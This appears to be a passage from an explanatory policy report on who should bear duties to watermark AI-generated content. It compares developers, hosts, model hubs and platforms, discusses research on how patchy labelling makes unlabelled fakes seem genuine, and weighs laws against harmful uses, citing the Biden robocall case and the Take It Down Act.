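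A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. Platforms would have to read marks in recognised formats, keep them and show them to users, without having to guess about other content. Platforms could afford this, and it would stop them from wasting the work of companies that add marks. But it would not address unmarked output from old models.

### Comparing the four

Suppose 1,000 AI-generated pictures reach a social network. Commercial services made 800, and people at home made 150 with old models and 50 with new ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate how far each duty reaches.

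A duty for app makers and hosts could cover the 800. A duty for developers could add some or all of the 50 and would also help some hosts. A duty for hubs might gradually reduce the 150 as people replaced their models. The platform would see all 1,000 pictures but could read marks on at most 850, and would have to guess about the rest. Old home copies could account for a much higher share of pictures meant to deceive.

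| Who has the duty | What escapes | Who pays, and can small firms afford it? | What people may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Old copies, and new ones after heavy modification | Developers; affordable for large companies, harder for volunteers | Some freedom to publish and study unmarked models |
| App makers and hosts | Output from private copies | The company and its customers; small firms need ready-made tools | Little, unless marks or records identify users |
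| Model hubs | Copies people already have, and downloads from other sites | Hubs and uploaders; testing every model could ruin a small hub | Access to older models for research and hobbies |
| Platforms, reading marks only | Unmarked content, whatever its source | Mostly large companies | Privacy, if metadata contains personal details |
| Platforms, detecting all AI content | Fakes the detector misses | Large companies; too expensive for many small sites | Genuine posts wrongly labelled, and possibly anonymity |

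The option in the second row would get the most content marked with the least intrusion, which supports the EU's choice. Its weakness is the burden on small firms. Requiring commercial developers to supply marking tools would ease that burden more effectively than exempting the firms. Adding the narrow platform duty would keep more of the marks intact.

### Do unmarked fakes look more genuine?

If most AI content is marked, people may come to expect labels on AI pictures and assume that a picture without one is real. WITNESS warned the drafters that incomplete and inconsistent labelling would affect how much people trust unlabelled material.

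Psychologists have measured a similar effect with news. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand showed Americans true and false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Participants who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some of the false headlines would consider sharing 16.1% of the ones with a warning and 36.2% of the ones without.

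The warnings therefore had a benefit of 13.7 percentage points and a side effect of 6.4 points. If both stayed the same size, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of them:

16.1s + 36.2(1 − s) < 29.8

Here s is the share of false headlines with a warning. People would probably read less into a missing warning if warnings were rare, so the side effect should shrink and the true threshold may be lower. The calculation is still a reason to worry about patchy labelling, which Indicator found on the platforms it tested.

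A warning that a headline is false is stronger than a label saying that AI made a picture. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people trust them less, whether the headlines were true or false, but only about a third as much as labelling them false did. AI labels might therefore have a smaller side effect on unlabelled content too. The figures from 2020 describe what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

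When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, participants no longer gave unmarked false headlines extra credibility, and would have shared 26.9% of them. This supports signing genuine photographs as well as marking AI content, because people then learn that a picture with neither signal is of unknown origin.

A hidden watermark can't mislead anyone until a platform or detector displays a result. Providers can limit the harm by having their tools report "no supported mark found" instead of "not AI-generated", and platforms could avoid presenting unlabelled posts as checked. The risk is a good reason for careful wording and wide coverage, but it hardly justifies abandoning marks.

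### Should the law target harmful uses instead?

Another approach is to regulate what people do with AI content, whichever model they use. Most generated pictures and texts are harmless, and a law against fraud applies equally whether the output comes from a service that marks its content or from a copy of a model from 2022. Clifford Chance reports notable industry interest in risk-based rules, and warns that if harmless synthetic content carries the same labels as deceptive fakes, people may stop learning anything from the labels.

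For example, in January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, fined him $6 million for using false caller information. Lingo Telecom, a telephone company that had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

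The authorities didn't need a watermarking rule to penalize Kramer, and they could have imposed the same penalties if he had used a home copy of an open-weight model. But voters had heard the message before the penalties came, and a jury later acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges. Investigators also had telephone records to follow, and they may not have a similar trail for an anonymous picture.

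Laws can also give victims a quick remedy without requiring them to prove which model someone used. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim has to find the image first, and copies may remain elsewhere, but the law reaches the output of old models in a way that no marking duty can.

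Supporters of general marking reasonably object that a provider can't reliably mark only harmful content, because it has to add the mark when the model produces the picture, before anyone knows how people will use it. A customer may ask for a realistic photograph of a flooded street for a film and later post it as news. A provider that marked only pictures made for deception would have left this one unmarked.

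The complaint about too many labels applies more to visible labels, which the EU already limits mainly to deepfakes and certain texts of public interest. A machine-readable mark is invisible, so adding it to harmless pictures doesn't tire anyone.

Companies that sell AI services can routinely mark everything they generate, and a marking law can hold them to it. Someone who makes a fake at home to ruin a neighbour's reputation won't add a mark just because the law requires it, so the law has to deal with the deception or abuse itself. Enforcing that kind of law takes publicly funded police, courts and regulators with enough time and skill to investigate.
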